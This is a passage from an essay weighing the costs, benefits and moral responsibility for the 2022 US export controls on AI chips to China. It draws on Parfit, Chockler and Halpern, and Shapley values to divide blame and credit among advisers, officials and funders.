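The Cairo Review gives the fullest list of harms. It says the controls cost American and allied chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars, brought on China's minerals bans, blocked an international system for AI safety, and raised the risk of war.

The lost sales are real but hard to add up. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, even as China's share of its total revenue fell from 21% to 13%. The claim about safety cooperation is too strong. China attended the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, 13 months after the October 2022 controls, and signed its declaration. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Cairo Review's writer was in Paris in February 2025 when China introduced its own network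 of AI safety organisations. The two governments might have agreed on more without the controls, but nobody knows what.

The export controls may have affected the risk of a war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips. If Beijing came to believe that those chips had helped American companies get close to AGI, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not have. This is speculative, but even a small effect would matter. If the controls raised the chance of a war that killed a million people by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected toll would be 1,000 lives. The controls could also have lowered that chance by delaying a moment when China overtook the United States and both sides grew nervous, so it is unclear whether they made war more or less likely.

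Buchanan's defence is that a lead "buys us time", but he adds that a government that fails to use the time gets "zero points". He compares this to the tank, which Britain and France introduced in the First World War and Germany used to overrun Europe in the Second. He wants the government to use the time to bring AI into the military and intelligence agencies, and in late 2025 he worried that it was going in the wrong direction by dismissing the people who could do it. He thinks opponents should have objected that Washington lacks the staff to enforce such rules. He rejects that objection, but the illegal purchases from TSMC suggest that it had some force.

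Safety advocates would instead judge the time gained by whether companies and governments used it to learn how to control powerful AI. Even someone sure that export controls gained a year or two would have to show that people used that time well.

The restriction on EUV machines seems to have held China back most, but it owed little to CSET. CSET's former staff contributed most to the ban on AI chips, which has the weakest evidence of success. Defending the advocates by pointing to China's struggling chip factories therefore partly credits them with the work of Trump's first administration.

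### What could they have foreseen?

A week after the rule came out, Stephen Clare, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as poppinfresh, suggested that the controls might in the long run spur "a powerful and entirely decoupled AI industry within China" (poppinfresh, 2022, *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*). He thought it plausible that decoupling would make conflict more likely, because it lowers the cost of breaking off trade, but he also saw the argument that delaying China's rise could prevent a war. He ended up unsure, and asked who was studying how the controls might hurt cooperation on pandemics and climate change.

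Some commenters were blunter. One expected the rule to slow Chinese AI by a few years but said it "definitely increases the chances of war with China" and would leave the United States unable to trade chips for safety standards. Geoffrey Miller thought it would signal to China that it was in an arms race, and so encourage it to invest more. Others were impressed by how carefully the officials had designed the policy. Another doubted that worry about transformative AI had motivated it, which suggests that this part of the movement did not see the rule as its own work.

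These posts show that intelligent outsiders could see the main risks within days, but the evidence that the drafters had considered them beforehand comes from their own papers and colleagues. Khan had warned in his papers that China might retaliate and that Chinese buyers might turn to Chinese factories, and the Treasury raised the second risk again while the team was writing the rule. Even the use of minerals was predictable, because Beijing had held back rare earths from Japan in 2010 during an island dispute. The officials foresaw these risks and judged them worth taking.

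The funders' position is different. Open Philanthropy knew in 2019 that a race for technological superiority could be dangerous, because it wrote that in its grant notice. But the chip ban went against what CSET was publishing, and a donor could hardly have foreseen then that some of the centre's staff would change their minds in office. Nobody could reasonably have predicted Trump's 2025 tariffs or his willingness to use the chip controls as a bargaining tool.

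Another objection, from the Effective Altruism Forum commenter alesziegler, is that Washington should have proposed an international framework for AI first and imposed chip controls only if China refused to join, much as it tied its sanctions on Russia to the invasion of Ukraine. In the commenter's view, an agreement needs both leverage and trust, and America already had plenty of leverage over China but little trust. The commenter also expects superintelligence to go badly whichever country builds it, and so values an American lead less than a hawk would.

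That commenter wrote after Trump had loosened the controls and says the argument is far from certain, so the comment is not evidence that anyone gave this advice in 2022. The closest position inside the government was the Treasury's wish to keep its leverage over China. It is also unclear what Washington would have offered. As alesziegler admits, the Biden administration had no plan to limit its own AI development, so a proposal to China in 2021 might have been little more than a step toward the same controls.

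### Blame when many people act together

Even if the harm was real and foreseeable, the advocates can say that hawks would have done the same without them. Derek Parfit addressed this defence in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The mistakes are ways of reasoning about one's own part in what a group does, such as counting only one's share of a joint result, or ignoring chances or effects because they are small.

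The mistake most relevant to chip policy is to look only at the effects of single acts. In Parfit's example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. By the but-for test, neither gunman has harmed him, since he would have died anyway. Parfit argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

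He then has to limit who belongs to the group, or every bystander could be added. He picks the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. This works well for the two gunmen but gives an odd result for the chip ban. Biden could have prevented the ban alone by refusing to approve it, so he would be the whole group and his advisers would be left out. A version that suits policymaking better would count every group that could have prevented the harm by acting differently, provided it needed all its members to do so. Biden is one such group. If either CSET's former staff or the other hawks could have persuaded him to approve the ban on their own, those two together are another, and neither can offer the excuse that the other would have persuaded him anyway.

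The argument about excuses also works without Parfit's definitions. If the NSC team, the Pentagon and the hawks in Congress can each escape blame by pointing to the others, then nobody is to blame for a policy that dozens of people worked to bring about. The more supporters a harmful policy had, the less anyone would have to answer for it. If the policy would have happened without a particular person, that person can have less to regret about their effect on it, but this cannot excuse everyone who took part.

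Parfit's reasoning rules out one defence, but it doesn't show that the controls were wrong or that they did more harm than good. The two gunmen meant to kill, whereas the officials thought they were protecting their country, and they may have been right.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility. An actor's degree of responsibility measures how close she was to being necessary for the outcome. Her degree of blame is the responsibility she would expect to bear, averaged over all the situations she thought possible before she acted and weighted by how likely she thought each was. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman is fully responsible for the death and the others are not responsible at all, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

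Suppose a hypothetical official in 2022 thinks there is a 40% chance that a chip ban will bring serious retaliation from China. She also thinks there is a 50% chance that the hawks could have won without her team, which makes her expected responsibility for the ban 0.75. Her degree of blame for the retaliation is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, whether or not China retaliates. If she had thought retaliation impossible, it would be 0.

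That last result looks too lenient, since people could reduce their blame by not thinking. Chockler and Halpern address this by allowing the calculation to use what the actor should have known. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effects may be to blame if any competent doctor would have known about them. If a careful official would have put the chance of retaliation at 70%, the degree of blame rises to about 0.53. Khan's papers and the Treasury's objections had alerted the team to the risks, so they probably knew most of what they should have known.

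Beijing is responsible for restricting its minerals, but even blaming it fully leaves room to blame Washington, because blame for a harm doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. A remaining defence of Washington is that Beijing acted freely, and the legal scholars Hart and Honoré thought that a free and deliberate act by someone else usually breaks the causal chain between an earlier act and the harm. That defence is weaker when the response was expected, and officials who planned for retaliation can hardly disown it.

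### The same share of credit and cost

Anyone who claims a share of the credit for a policy should accept the same share of the blame for its harms, because the benefits and harms both result from the policy's adoption. If an adviser's work accounts for a third of a rule's existence, it also accounts for a third of the effects, good or bad, that follow from that rule alone.

The Shapley value is additive, so a group's net share equals its share of the benefits minus its share of the harms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chip ban brought 60 units of benefit and 45 of harm, and that CSET's former staff have a share of one third. They get 20 units of credit and 15 of blame, a net gain of 5. A fundraiser who mentions only the 20 and a critic who mentions only the 15 each leave out half of the calculation. Using different measures for benefits and harms is also misleading. If the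 group's counterfactual impact is 0.5, someone could use that for the benefits and the Shapley value for the harms, and claim 30 units of credit against 15 of blame.

Under this rule, people are responsible only for their share in a particular policy, not for everything that happened afterwards, so the 2022 team bears no responsibility for the tariff war. The rule also applies to each measure separately. An adviser who shaped the equipment controls but had nothing to do with the chip ban should answer only for the equipment controls, and cannot take credit for the chip ban.

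One could also object that people usually deserve praise only for good results they were aiming at, but can deserve blame for bad ones they merely foresaw. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found in 2003 that most people judge this way. He described a company chairman who approves a profitable project and says he doesn't care about its effect on the environment. When the effect was harmful, 82% of participants said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but when it was beneficial, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. So an adviser who wanted only to weaken China's military might deserve no moral praise if the controls happened to make AI safer, and some blame if they made war more likely. That affects how to judge the adviser's character, but not how much of each result came from the advice.

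The rule's demands on actual people are modest. If RAND takes pride in having informed the October 2023 chip rules, as Matheny's remark to its staff suggests, it has a part, however small, in China's graphite restrictions later that month. Coefficient Giving takes credit for building up the field, so it should count the careers that led to the chip ban as well as the research it prefers to mention. Buchanan already comes close to following the rule, since he claims the policy as his group's work, wishes it had gone further, and says that cutting China off from such technology should not be done lightly.

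Davis says the CSET network was principally responsible for the controls, then lists their costs as lost exports, tension and retaliation. If the network is responsible for those costs, it is also responsible for whatever the 2022 equipment rules did to slow Chinese chipmaking, which he leaves out. The hawks who supported the controls also share responsibility for both the benefits and the costs. Biden approved the rule and Sullivan argued for the largest possible lead, so on any reasonable division each has a larger share of both than an analyst who wrote a paper about lithography.
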